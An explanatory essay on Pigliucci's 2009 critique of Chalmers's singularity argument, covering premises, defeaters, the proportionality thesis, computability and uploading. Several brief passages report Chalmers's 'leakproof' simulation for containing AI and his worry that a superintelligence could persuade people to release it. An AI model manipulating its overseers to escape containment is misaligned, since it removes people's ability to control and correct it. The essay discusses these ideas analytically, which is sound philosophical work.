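# Massimo Pigliucci's criticism of David Chalmers's singularity argument

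## What argument was Pigliucci answering?

A singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one. In a series of talks in 2009, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a singularity will occur unless something of a particular kind prevents it. Massimo Pigliucci, also a philosopher, attended one of the talks in New York, was unimpressed, and replied with a blog post, "David Chalmers and the Singularity that will probably not come". The title is a forecast, but most of the post attacks Chalmers's argument. The forecast and the argument need separate treatment because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

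Chalmers is an Australian philosopher of mind who wrote *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and in 2009 held posts at the Australian National University and New York University. Pigliucci is a philosopher at the City University of New York (CUNY). He ran the blog Rationally Speaking, where he returned to the subject in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* (2011).

### The talk, the post and the paper

Chalmers gave the first of the talks on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a New York conference of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He took the material to the West Point military academy later that month and to the CUNY Graduate Center in November, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. Pigliucci begins his post by saying that he had seen Chalmers at the Graduate Center the day before, which dates the post to November 2009, as does the blog's archive. Writers often give 2010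 instead, the year Chalmers published the written version, *The Singularity*, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reposted Pigliucci's text in May 2014, and its copy has that date.

So Pigliucci was answering a talk and the discussion after it. He could not have read the paper, which runs to nearly sixty pages. Chalmers thanks his audiences at the Summit, West Point and CUNY for discussion, and he may well have fixed problems in print that were still in the talk Pigliucci heard. Two other listeners' accounts help show what Chalmers said. Wood wrote up the Summit talk the next morning in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009). Richard Brown heard Chalmers at the Graduate Center, and in *The Singularity and Simulation* (2009) he treats that talk and the Summit talk as the same.

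### Good's idea

The core of Chalmers's argument dates to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

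Chalmers makes the recursion explicit. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than they are. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

Chalmers separates this from the "speed explosion", which starts from the regular doubling of computer speed. If AI systems design the processors and each doubling makes the designers twice as fast, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so all the doublings together would take no more than four years. Either explosion could happen without the other. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent as well as twice as fast, and there were no physical limits, speed and intelligence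 would both pass every finite level within those four years. Chalmers thinks there would be physical limits. He uses the word "singularity" only for Good's recursion, with or without a speed explosion.

### The premises and their terms

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

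1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. Once there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Therefore, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

In Chalmers's paper, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three waits, which is still "within centuries", perhaps with an extra century allowed. Pigliucci summarizes the talk with the same three steps and the same qualification about defeaters, but he writes only "soon" where the paper gives these time spans.

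A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, and motivational ones, where people or machines decide not to build a successor or prevent others from building it. He says a broader definition, "anything that would prevent a singularity", would make the conclusion nearly trivial. If people turned out to lack the ability to build AI at all, that would make the first premise false, but it wouldn't count as a defeater. He concedes that the line between an unfavourable circumstance and a missing capacity is sometimes blurry.

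### Why expect AI at all?

Chalmers gives two arguments. One relies on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, that people will before long be able to emulate this machine, and that an emulation of it would be AI. He bases the first claim on biology, since every other organ appears to be a machine too. He supports the second by holding that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, and he sees no limit to the progress of such work. The third is true almost by definition, because for this argument Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone and leaves consciousness out of it.

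Whether "within centuries" allows enough time is a matter of judgement. In a reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2012) allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever else inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout matters to intelligence, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates.

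The other argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to duplicate, and Chalmers accepts this as a possible way to resist the argument.

Pigliucci heard the version of Chalmers's case that relied most on evolution. At the Summit, Wood reports, Chalmers considered four routes to greater intelligence. He rated direct programming "really hard", learning "still hard" and emulation "not extendible", and favored simulated evolution. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) also reports that he rejected emulation as the path to superintelligence. The paper presents the two arguments side by side. By 2012 Chalmers had given evolution a secondary role, partly because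 evolutionary history is complex and partly because of a selection effect, since only creatures on planets where intelligence did evolve are around to ask how easy it was.

### From AI to AI+

This step depends on the claim that the first AI will be produced by an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If it is, then by definition somebody will be able to extend the method and get AI+.

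Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't easily be improved to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one example, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not produce genius babies. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because past a certain point a more accurate emulation only copies the same mind more closely. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution look more promising, since engineers routinely improve them.

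Emulation became Chalmers's main reason for expecting AI, but it does not lead to AI+ by itself. He answers that emulations would help people find a method that does. People could run them on faster hardware or in large groups, alter them, or study them to learn how cognition works. When a critic doubted that any method is extendible without limit, Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that he uses a different argument for progress beyond AI+.

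### From AI+ to AI++

That argument is Good's, which Chalmers recasts as a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, and let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. For every later generation, AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ creates and that exceeds its creator by at least δ. The reasoning then has three parts:

- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁. This is true by definition.
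- If there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
- If the sequence continues, it eventually reaches AI++.

The argument needs a minimum step δ because, if the gains shrank towards zero, the sequence could go on forever and still stay below some ceiling. This minimum can also be a ratio. If each system were 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator, and superintelligence meant a hundred times human intelligence, reaching it from the human level would take 49 generations.

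The second of the three parts is the one that needs defending, because it depends on AIₙ being able to build something better than itself. AIₙ is more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, the system that built it, by at least δ. If the extra intelligence brings a matching improvement in design ability, AIₙ can build something at least δ better than the best that AIₙ₋₁ could build, and therefore at least δ better than AIₙ. A system that has this ability will use it absent defeaters, by the definition of a defeater.

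That reasoning depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument and thinks an opponent's best hope may be to deny it, for instance by arguing for diminishing returns. The thesis has to hold only for one class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. To justify the words "soon after", he separately assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains.

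This argument treats intelligence as a single quantity comparable across systems. Chalmers knows that many researchers deny there is such a quantity, so he offers a version that does without it. This version uses any self-amplifying capacity, which he labels G, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then absent defeaters G will explode, and so will any other capacity that rises with it. Programming ability is his example of a possible G, and some particular kind of reasoning might rise with it. G also came up at the Graduate Center, and Pigliucci disliked the idea.

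### What Chalmers expected

Chalmers argued that superintelligence is coming, but he was cautious about dates. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put its chance of arriving before 2100 above one half. He thought the bottleneck was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide. He had been vaguer at the Graduate Center, where, by Brown's account, he suggested that AI might come within 3,000 years and that people who expected it within about fifty were too optimistic.

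Chalmers concluded that the singularity is a hypothesis to take very seriously, but he did not claim his argument was conclusive. He thought defeaters might well occur, most likely because people or machines would choose not to continue.

After reaching this conclusion in his talk, Chalmers proposed, in Wood's account, creating AI inside a "leakproof" simulated world that would let in no information from outside, so that its inhabitants could not manipulate the people watching them. He then considered how humans might join such a world by uploading, which means transferring a person's brain processes to a computer.

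### Pigliucci's objections

Pigliucci attacked nearly all of it. In the text that IEET reposted, he makes these complaints:

- Chalmers extrapolates from the growth of computing power, which is a bad way to predict anything whose causes one does not understand.
- He refused to say what AI, AI+ and AI++ mean.
- He gave no positive reasons for his premises and left it to others to prove him wrong.
- With "absent defeaters" attached, the argument says only that something is true unless something proves it untrue.
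- Intelligence is hard to define and harder to measure, and putting an unspecified G in its place does not help.
- Human intelligence may not be algorithmic, at least in the way computer programs are, and machines with enormous computing power are still nowhere near intelligent.
- The proposal about simulated evolution muddles several kinds of evolution, people could simply unplug a dangerous simulation, and it is unclear what uploading into one would even mean.

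He made these points with a good deal of mockery of Chalmers's haircut and supposed diet of science fiction, and ended by saying he was off to watch *Battlestar Galactica*. When readers objected, he added a postscript asking whether they had seen the haircut and telling them to lighten up because, he said, a blog is not a place for scholarly discussion.

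## Do his objections to the form of the argument succeed?

Most of Pigliucci's objections are to how Chalmers argued. He thought Chalmers extrapolated carelessly, left his terms undefined, gave no reasons, and protected his conclusion with an escape clause. Some of this criticism is fair to the talk as Pigliucci describes it but unfair to the paper, and some is unfair to both. Still, the paper does not fully answer any of the four objections.

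### Extrapolating from computing power

In the question period after Chalmers's talk, Pigliucci objected that Chalmers was projecting the growth of computing power forward to an explosion of intelligence, and that such a projection is unreliable when nobody understands what causes intelligence. Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation", but Pigliucci says that several colleagues told him afterwards that Chalmers had used it several times.

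Richard Brown, who was also there, couldn't remember whether Chalmers had used the word, but he was sure the argument didn't depend on it. In *The Singularity, Again*, written after a seminar on the finished paper, Brown says that Pigliucci understood the argument very poorly. In Brown's account, Chalmers argues first from the fact that blind evolution produced human intelligence and then from extendible methods, and neither step depends on processor speed. Brown had already given much the same answer in the comments on *The Singularity and Simulation*, to a reader who suspected singularity enthusiasts of confusing "more powerful" with "more intelligent".

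Brown was a sympathetic listener, but Pigliucci's own summary supports Brown, since none of the three premises it lists mentions computing power. Chalmers may have talked about extrapolation while describing the speed explosion, which starts from the regular doubling of processor speed. That would explain what Pigliucci's colleagues remembered, but the three premises would still not depend on extrapolation.

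Brown also complained about the post's tone, writing that Pigliucci "shames himself with his adolescent ad hominem abuse" and that such behavior does more than Chalmers's talk to give philosophers a bad name. Pigliucci does insult Chalmers over his hair and his taste for science fiction, which adds nothing to his case. But the insults don't refute his objections, because none of the objections depends on them.

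In the paper, Chalmers rejects forecasts based on hardware trends. His example is a 1996 prediction by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a singularity would come by 2021, which Yudkowsky had since abandoned. Chalmers also stipulates that making a system faster, with no other relevant change, does not make it more intelligent. So he agrees with Pigliucci that computing power is not the same as intelligence.

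Chalmers does still extrapolate, though more mildly, in the step from AI to AI+. He observes that every computational product soon becomes obsolete and says we should expect the same of AI. He defends the claim that AI+ will come "soon after" AI on the grounds that computer technology "always advances". Even his argument from extendible methods relies partly on the industry's record of improving its programs.

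Pigliucci's warning applies to these generalizations, most of all to the timing. Extendible methods may give us reason to think that AI+ is possible once there is AI. But whether it would take ten years or three hundred depends on how hard the improvements are, and we can't learn that from the history of ordinary software. Chalmers acknowledges that the history of AI up to 2010 suggested caution. Every path had proved surprisingly difficult, and the pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions that failed.

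### Undefined terms

Pigliucci says that Chalmers "consistently refused" to define AI, AI+ and AI++. Other accounts of the Summit talk cast doubt on this. Wood describes several slides on which Chalmers defined all three terms. *David Chalmers* (2009), a blog post written the day after the talk, also explains them. One of Pigliucci's readers linked to a video and pointed out that Chalmers does define his terms. If the Graduate Center talk was essentially the same, as Brown thought, Chalmers probably gave the definitions there too.

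The complaint makes more sense if it is about the word "intelligence", which all three definitions use. Without a way to measure intelligence, nobody could tell AI from AI+.

Chalmers accepts in the paper that this version of his argument needs such a measure. He adds that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, a difficulty that Pigliucci did not raise. Suppose that four successive generations of machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each generation after the first improves on the previous one by 100 per cent. If we replace each score with its logarithm to base 2, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the improvement falls from 100 per cent to 50 per cent and then to 33 per cent. Chalmers answers that we should consider only scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence. That seems reasonable, but Pigliucci could reply that those judgements are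 what he finds unclear.

According to Pigliucci, when people at the Graduate Center raised the problem of measurement, Chalmers said that the argument needed only a quantity G, which some mathematical function would connect to a set of cognitive capacities. Chalmers specified neither the function nor the capacities, and said that more work was needed. The paper contains that work, but no source shows that Pigliucci's question prompted it. Chalmers had already included G in the talk. In his announcement of the paper, reproduced in *David Chalmers* (2010), a post on another blog, he calls the paper a written version of the Summit talk. He does not name Pigliucci in his acknowledgements.

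### A worked example of G and H

In the paper, Chalmers pairs the self-amplifying capacity G with a second capacity, H, that we care about. He wants to show that if G explodes, H will explode with it. His G is different from the psychologists' g, a general factor in human intelligence, though one of Pigliucci's readers confused the two. For example, G could be programming ability, as Chalmers suggests, and H could be the ability to reason about scientific problems.

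Suppose that we can score programming ability and that people score 100. The argument first requires that people can write a program that is better at programming than they are. Say the best one they can write scores 120. The argument also requires that the ability to create programmers rises at least in proportion to programming ability. The new system is 1.2 times as good at programming as people are, so the best programmer it can create must score at least 1.2 times 120, or 144. That system can create one that scores 172.8, and so on. If each system creates the best programmer it can, programming ability passes a hundred times the human level by the 26th generation.

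Reasoning ability does not have to improve as fast as programming ability. Chalmers requires only that for any level of reasoning ability, however high, there is some level of programming ability above which every system reasons better than that. If a hundredfold improvement in reasoning takes a thousandfold improvement in programming, it arrives in the 38th generation, only 12 generations later than if the two had improved at the same rate. But if reasoning ability levels off, so that beyond some point better programmers are no better at science, programming ability will explode but reasoning ability will not.

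The arithmetic works, but it depends on three assumptions about the world. People must be able to create a better programmer than themselves, better programmers must be able to create proportionately better programmers, and better programming ability must come with better scientific reasoning. Chalmers calls the first two "not unreasonable" and says much the same about a correlation between programming and reasoning. He also says that how well different capacities correlate is an open question, and that correlations found in people may not hold in machines.

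The chess computer Deep Blue shows why we can't take for granted that programming ability correlates with other abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses it as an example of a system that outperforms people at one task but can't apply its abilities to unrelated ones. One chess program doesn't prove that programming ability would be equally isolated, particularly since being good at chess doesn't help a machine create better chess players.

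Chalmers weakens the requirement in two ways. The correlations need to hold only within one type of system, provided that systems of that type can keep creating better ones. And G need not correlate with H directly, so long as it correlates with the ability to create systems that have H. A machine with no talent for science might still write a program that is good at it. This makes the correlation more plausible, but the machine would also have to choose to write that program.

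Pigliucci was right to be dissatisfied with the answer he reports, because we learn very little from an unspecified G connected to unspecified capacities. His complaint doesn't apply in the same form to the paper, because Chalmers states exactly what conditions G and H must meet. But Chalmers does not show that programming ability, or any other real capacity, meets them.

### The burden of proof

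Pigliucci also says that Chalmers did not give "a single reason" for his premises. According to Pigliucci, Chalmers simply stated each premise and added that if AI is possible, there is no reason to think AI+ is not. Pigliucci replies that a novel claim needs positive reasons.

That principle is sound, but Chalmers did give reasons. In the comments on *The Singularity and Simulation*, Brown repeats the argument from evolution he heard at the Graduate Center and says it makes AI plausible but isn't a knockdown argument. Pigliucci mentions simulated evolution later in his post, but he treats it as a bizarre addition to the argument, when it was Chalmers's main reason for expecting AI.

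Pigliucci may have had better grounds to object to the later steps. Another listener, writing in a piece titled *David Chalmers*, found the Summit talk very plausible except that Chalmers had assumed, without establishing it, that anything above human-level intelligence "is even possible to construct".

In the paper, Chalmers argues for each premise, and he answers this doubt by saying it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit on intelligence. He also asks opponents to say where they think the case fails, and proponents to show that nothing will block the explosion. Chalmers explained in 2012 that he had set out the premises separately so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to be clear about which one they rejected, which is a fair thing to ask of critics.

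Chalmers doesn't fully meet his own share of the burden of proof. His support is weakest for the proportionality thesis, on which the step from AI+ to AI++ depends. He suggests that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. He adds that small differences between people can have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing of importance. This comparison is good evidence that talent matters to invention, but weak evidence that intelligent systems can create successors proportionately better than themselves, because Turing's computer was not more intelligent than Turing.

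If the thesis were false, Chalmers says, a gain of 10 per cent might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the gains kept halving forever, they would raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent, compounded. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious objection of this type. His fallback is that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one he set out to defend.

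In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and he counts Chalmers's paper among its leading philosophical defences. Thorstad's objection is better than Pigliucci's because he accepts that Chalmers gave reasons and questions whether they are strong enough to support such an ambitious claim.

### Defeaters

When someone asked Chalmers what he meant by a defeater, he replied, in Pigliucci's paraphrase, that it was pretty much anything humans or nature could throw at the development of AI. Pigliucci concluded that, without a classification of defeaters, making an exception for them left the argument empty.

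A prediction can have exceptions and still be informative. "The glass will break when it hits the floor, unless someone catches it first" tells us something because we can find out whether someone caught the glass without first asking whether it broke. "Absent defeaters" would be empty if we could recognize a defeater only by noticing that no singularity had happened. But even the answer Pigliucci reports doesn't count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater. It covers events and human actions that get in the way of building AI, but not the possibility that nobody is able to build it. In the comments on *The Singularity, Again*, Brown similarly describes defeaters as catastrophes or active attempts to stop AI.

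The paper does contain a classification. Chalmers lists several obstacles that might prevent a singularity, and only some of them are defeaters:

| Obstacle | Is it a defeater? | Effect on the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human intelligence is already near the upper limit | No | A premise is false, because there is little or no room above the human level |
| People can't create anything more intelligent than themselves | No | The step from AI to AI+ fails |
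| The gains shrink with each generation | No | The step from AI+ to AI++ fails |
| G does not bring other important capacities with it | No | G may explode, but the capacities people care about do not |
| A disaster or a shortage of resources | Yes (situational) | The argument can be sound even though superintelligence never arrives |
| People or machines choose not to create successors, or stop others from doing so | Yes (motivational) | The same |

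Chalmers calls the first three obstacles structural, the fourth a correlation obstacle, and the last two manifestation obstacles. The argument is not empty, because he could not save it by pointing to the words "absent defeaters" if any of the first four obstacles turned out to be real.

But those words weaken the conclusion, particularly because Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. He discussed them with cadets and staff at West Point, who agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then create it first. He also thought that AI+ systems might decline to create successors because they saw that doing so was against their interests. Popular Science's report of the Summit talk mentions a similar possibility. If that happened, Pigliucci's title would be correct, but Chalmers's argument could still be sound.

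Pigliucci's objection does have some force when the obstacle is limited resources, the example in Chalmers's footnote, because a shortage could count as either an unfavourable circumstance or a missing capacity. Suppose that running a human-level AI takes more energy than any society could ever supply. If we say that people have the capacity to create AI but a lack of energy defeats it, the first premise survives. If we say that they never had the capacity, the premise is false. If defenders of the argument always chose the first description, no failure caused by a shortage would count against them. Chalmers says the unclear boundary doesn't matter much for his purposes. It would matter even less if he counted only temporary shortages as defeaters and treated permanent ones as showing that the capacity was missing.

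Finally, Pigliucci thought that the easiest way to deal with a dangerous AI++ would be to unplug the machines running its virtual world. According to Popular Science, Chalmers listed pulling the plug as an option in his Summit talk, but preferred that people integrate with the machines. In the paper, he doubts that people would stay in control of the decision, because a superintelligence that learned enough about them could persuade them to let it out. He adds that switching off conscious systems would be a form of genocide, and suggests slowing the simulation down instead. Unplugging the machines before they reached AI++ would be a motivational defeater, which the argument allows for, and unplugging them afterwards would not make the conclusion false, because superintelligence would already have arrived.

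## Was he right to doubt that computers could be intelligent?

Most of Pigliucci's objections could be correct without making a singularity any less likely. Only one passage in his Rationally Speaking post gives a reason to believe the forecast in its title. There he said that AI had made little progress after decades of attempts, probably because human intelligence "may not be algorithmic", or at least not in the way programs are. He added that machines already had far more computing power and speed than a human mind and were still nowhere near intelligent, so a lack of power or speed could not be the obstacle.

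This was a fair description of AI in 2009, and Chalmers also thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. But Pigliucci suspected there might be none to find. Slow progress couldn't settle that disagreement, because a hard but solvable problem also takes a long time to solve.

### What "algorithmic" means

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone could follow without insight, such as the school method for long division. The claim that human intelligence is not algorithmic could mean only that the brain doesn't work the way a program does, or it could mean that no program, however it worked, could reproduce what the brain does. A storm, for example, doesn't follow a program, but a program can still predict its path.

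Pigliucci's forecast requires the stronger claim that no program could reproduce what the brain does. When readers accused him of vitalism, the discredited view that living things depend on forces outside ordinary physics, he retreated to a weaker claim. He explained in a postscript that he had meant only that brains are not "directly analogous to computers", which he thought quite obvious. This answers the charge of vitalism, as does the post's earlier statement that intelligence and consciousness come from a physical brain. But the weaker claim barely supports his forecast, because a machine could match human abilities without working like a brain.

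In the postscript, Pigliucci also questions the word "algorithm." If it means any method of solving a problem in a finite number of steps, he asks, what problem is the brain solving? Is it survival, or which movie to see? He warns that a term broad enough to cover everything explains nothing. This is a good reason to avoid calling the brain an algorithm, but not to doubt that a program could compute what a brain would do. A program can simulate a storm even though storms don't solve problems.

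A commenter called ppnl pressed him on this point, arguing that "algorithmic" just meant computable and that all computers can compute the same set of things, though some take much longer. The commenter asked how anyone could understand something that wasn't computable. Pigliucci replied that he understood plenty of things he wasn't convinced were computable, such as his taste in art and his attraction to some women and not others. But people often can't state the rules behind their own preferences, and that doesn't show that no program could predict them.

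Pigliucci's other example was Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If computing power were the same as intelligence, he said, Deep Blue would be vastly more intelligent than Kasparov, but it was only better at chess. Another reader objected that it wasn't clearly better even at chess, since it had lost their first match and won the second after Kasparov took unusual risks. Pigliucci accepted the correction but kept his point. The point is sound, but it isn't an objection to Chalmers, who also distinguished computing power from intelligence.

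ppnl also denied that computers had more processing power than brains. A desktop processor of the time had about 730 million transistors, a brain has about a hundred billion neurons, and it would probably take many transistors to do the work of one neuron. Pigliucci answered that neurons and transistors work very differently. They do, but that makes his own comparison of brains with machines equally doubtful. If 2009 computers had much less power than a brain, their failures tell us little about whether intelligence is algorithmic.

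### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers argues in his paper that we could build AI even if the stronger claim is true and no program could do what a brain does, because his argument doesn't require AI to be a conventional program, or even a computational system. He considers the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thinks the brain doesn't work by applying rules to symbols. If either is right, the brain could still be a mechanical system, and engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes.

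In 2012 Chalmers added that even an ordinary computer might by itself direct the assembly of a machine that used non-computational processes, if it could observe and manipulate those processes in nature. This reply works well against Pigliucci because he agrees that the brain is physical. He could still argue that such a machine would take longer than a few centuries to build, but he would need evidence about how hard the engineering is.

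Chalmers has a different answer for the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argue that a perfect emulation of a brain might still have no mind. He responds to this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. He says that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent". Behaviour is enough for his argument because the intelligence explosion depends on machines designing better machines, and a design works equally well whether or not its designer was conscious.

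### Simulated sugar

In 2010 Pigliucci debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on the video site Bloggingheads.tv. *New Transcript*, an announcement from Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, describes the debate as an attempt to examine the assumptions behind the singularity. Pigliucci's main argument was an analogy with photosynthesis, which Disagreeable Me's *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) quotes from the transcript. Scientists understand the chemistry of photosynthesis well enough to simulate it on a computer, but the simulation will never produce sugar, because that requires the right chemicals as well as the right logical structure. Pigliucci thought the same might be true of minds.

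Yudkowsky answered that a system that can solve problems across a broad enough range of areas is intelligent, because that is what the word means. Pigliucci thought such a system might only be simulating intelligence. He soon turned to consciousness, pointing out that it occurs together with intelligence in humans, the clearest case we have.

The analogy fails for intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense. Sugar is a physical substance, but the solution to a problem is information, which is just as useful when it comes from a simulation. A simulated calculator gives correct sums, and if a simulated engineer designed a faster chip, a factory could make it. In 2009, ppnl had made a similar argument that a simulated tornado can't destroy a house, but a simulated brain in control of a body should be able to walk and talk.

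The analogy does make sense for consciousness, which might depend on the brain's chemistry as sugar depends on a plant's. Disagreeable Me rejects this too, arguing that a simulated computation is a real computation. But this objection works only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which Pigliucci denies. In *Mind Uploading*, a book chapter taken from the 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) describes the disagreement more neutrally. Some properties depend only on how a system is organized, and a simulation with the same organization will have them too. A simulated computer is a computer for this reason, while a simulated rainstorm isn't wet because wetness depends on more than organization. Chalmers thinks consciousness depends only on organization and Pigliucci thinks it may not, and the analogies with sugar and calculators don't settle the question.

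A reader of Disagreeable Me's post was unsure whether Pigliucci thought a computer could behave exactly like a human brain. If it could, the reader said, it could also develop AI, and biology would have no bearing on the singularity. Disagreeable Me replied that Pigliucci seemed agnostic about this and so didn't have much to say about the singularity.

### Carbon and silicon

In the comments below his 2011 post, which is mostly an attack on Ray Kurzweil, Pigliucci returned to his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He said he was suspicious of "substrate neutrality", the idea that a mind could run on any suitable material. He compared it to speculation about life based on silicon, which has a much more limited chemistry than carbon. Silicon life might be possible, but we can't take it for granted, and he thought we should be just as cautious about silicon minds.

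This comparison also supports doubts about consciousness more than doubts about performance. Living things have to carry out chemical reactions, so chemistry limits what they can be made of. Calculation is less restricted by material, and both gears and transistors can do it. To turn the silicon analogy into an argument about performance, Pigliucci would need to name a problem that people can solve only because of their brain chemistry, and he didn't. He said he had never ruled out uploading in principle and only thought that its advocates had not done the necessary work in philosophy and cognitive science.

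The post itself makes a different argument, which Pigliucci thought might be decisive. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligence would eventually spread from Earth and fill the universe. If so, Pigliucci asked, why hadn't a singularity on some other planet already done this? He adapted the question from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had asked why we see no aliens, and suggested calling it the "Pigliucci paradox". It is a reasonable challenge to Kurzweil, though it may only show that intelligent life is rare. It is a weaker objection to Chalmers, who concludes that there will be superintelligence but doesn't claim that it will fill the universe. When a reader pointed out that Chalmers and Kurzweil were defending different ideas, Pigliucci replied that he didn't see how there could be an intelligence explosion without accelerating change.

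### The 2014 chapter

Pigliucci made his most academic reply to Chalmers in the 2014 book *Intelligence Unbound*. In his chapter, Chalmers asks whether an uploaded person would be conscious and whether they would be the same person. Pigliucci (2014), in *Mind uploading*, answers no, or at least probably not, to both questions. John Danaher, a legal scholar who writes about the philosophy of technology, assessed the exchange in two posts on the IEET website. He thought that Pigliucci made a good point about consciousness but missed Chalmers's main argument about identity.

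To argue that uploads can be conscious, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing your neurons one by one with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. You behave as you always have, and your consciousness must disappear suddenly, fade gradually or remain. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that replacing one tiny component would make it vanish. If it faded, you would be losing much of your experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed, which he also finds implausible. He concludes that it would remain. Danaher suspects that Chalmers's reason for rejecting gradual fading already assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system's parts work together and not on what they are made of. He also thinks that Chalmers makes a "pretty colossal assumption" in supposing that we know what a perfect replacement would involve.

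Pigliucci's reply begins with the computational theory of mind, the view that mental processes are computations. Danaher reports in his second post on the IEET site that Pigliucci gives two reasons to doubt it. One is that Jerry Fodor, a founder of the theory, came to think that specialized "modular" mental processes are computational but "global" ones are not. Pigliucci counts consciousness among the global ones. Danaher calls this little more than an appeal to authority, since Pigliucci leaves out Fodor's reasons and doesn't mention the psychologist Steven Pinker's published reply to Fodor.

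The other reason concerns the Church–Turing thesis. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a fixed table of rules. According to the thesis, it can do any calculation that a person could do by mechanically following rules. In a blog post written before the chapter, Pigliucci (2013) complained that philosophers such as Daniel Dennett had read far too much into the thesis. Following Jack Copeland, an expert on Turing, he pointed out that the thesis is about calculation by rules. It doesn't entail that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, so it doesn't entail that one can simulate a brain.

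Pigliucci and Copeland are right about this, but they have refuted only one argument for the computational theory, which could still be true. One of Pigliucci's readers replied that computers can simulate every known law of physics as precisely as we like. The reader added that "hypercomputers", hypothetical machines that can compute things no Turing machine can, need something like infinite time or memory. Brains may depend on some undiscovered physics that computers can't simulate, but nobody has found any sign of it. Danaher finds the Church–Turing point "pretty thin" because he thinks a computational theory of mind requires only some mechanism that represents and processes information, not necessarily a digital computer.

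Danaher is more impressed by what Pigliucci says about materials. Neurons grow, form connections and respond to chemical signals, and not just any material can do all that. Pigliucci writes of whether silicon neurons could work too, "They might or might not, we do not know." Danaher agrees, and adds that we don't know which details of the brain a copy would have to include. We can build an artificial heart because we can check from the outside that it does everything a heart needs to do, but we can't check for consciousness that way.

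We don't know whether conscious uploads are possible, which is a weaker claim than saying that they are impossible. Chalmers would add that we have no idea how neurons produce consciousness either. Danaher's comparison with the heart helps Chalmers on performance, because we can check from the outside whether a machine proves theorems or designs chips, just as we can check whether an artificial heart pumps blood.

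On identity, Pigliucci compares two ways of uploading someone. In one, a machine scans the person's brain and creates a digital copy without harming the original. Most people would say the copy is somebody else. In the other, the scan destroys the brain. The copy is the same in both cases, so Pigliucci concludes that destructive uploading is suicide, or murder.

Danaher points out that Chalmers had already made this argument. Chalmers was undecided about it and said he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading, but he was more hopeful about gradual uploading. Suppose doctors replace one per cent of your brain at a time over several years. If you are the same person after each replacement as you were just before it, then you are the same person after all hundred. A critic would have to say which replacement ends your life, or explain why survival can be lost in small steps. Pigliucci's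 chapter doesn't discuss gradual uploading, and Danaher sides with Chalmers on this question.

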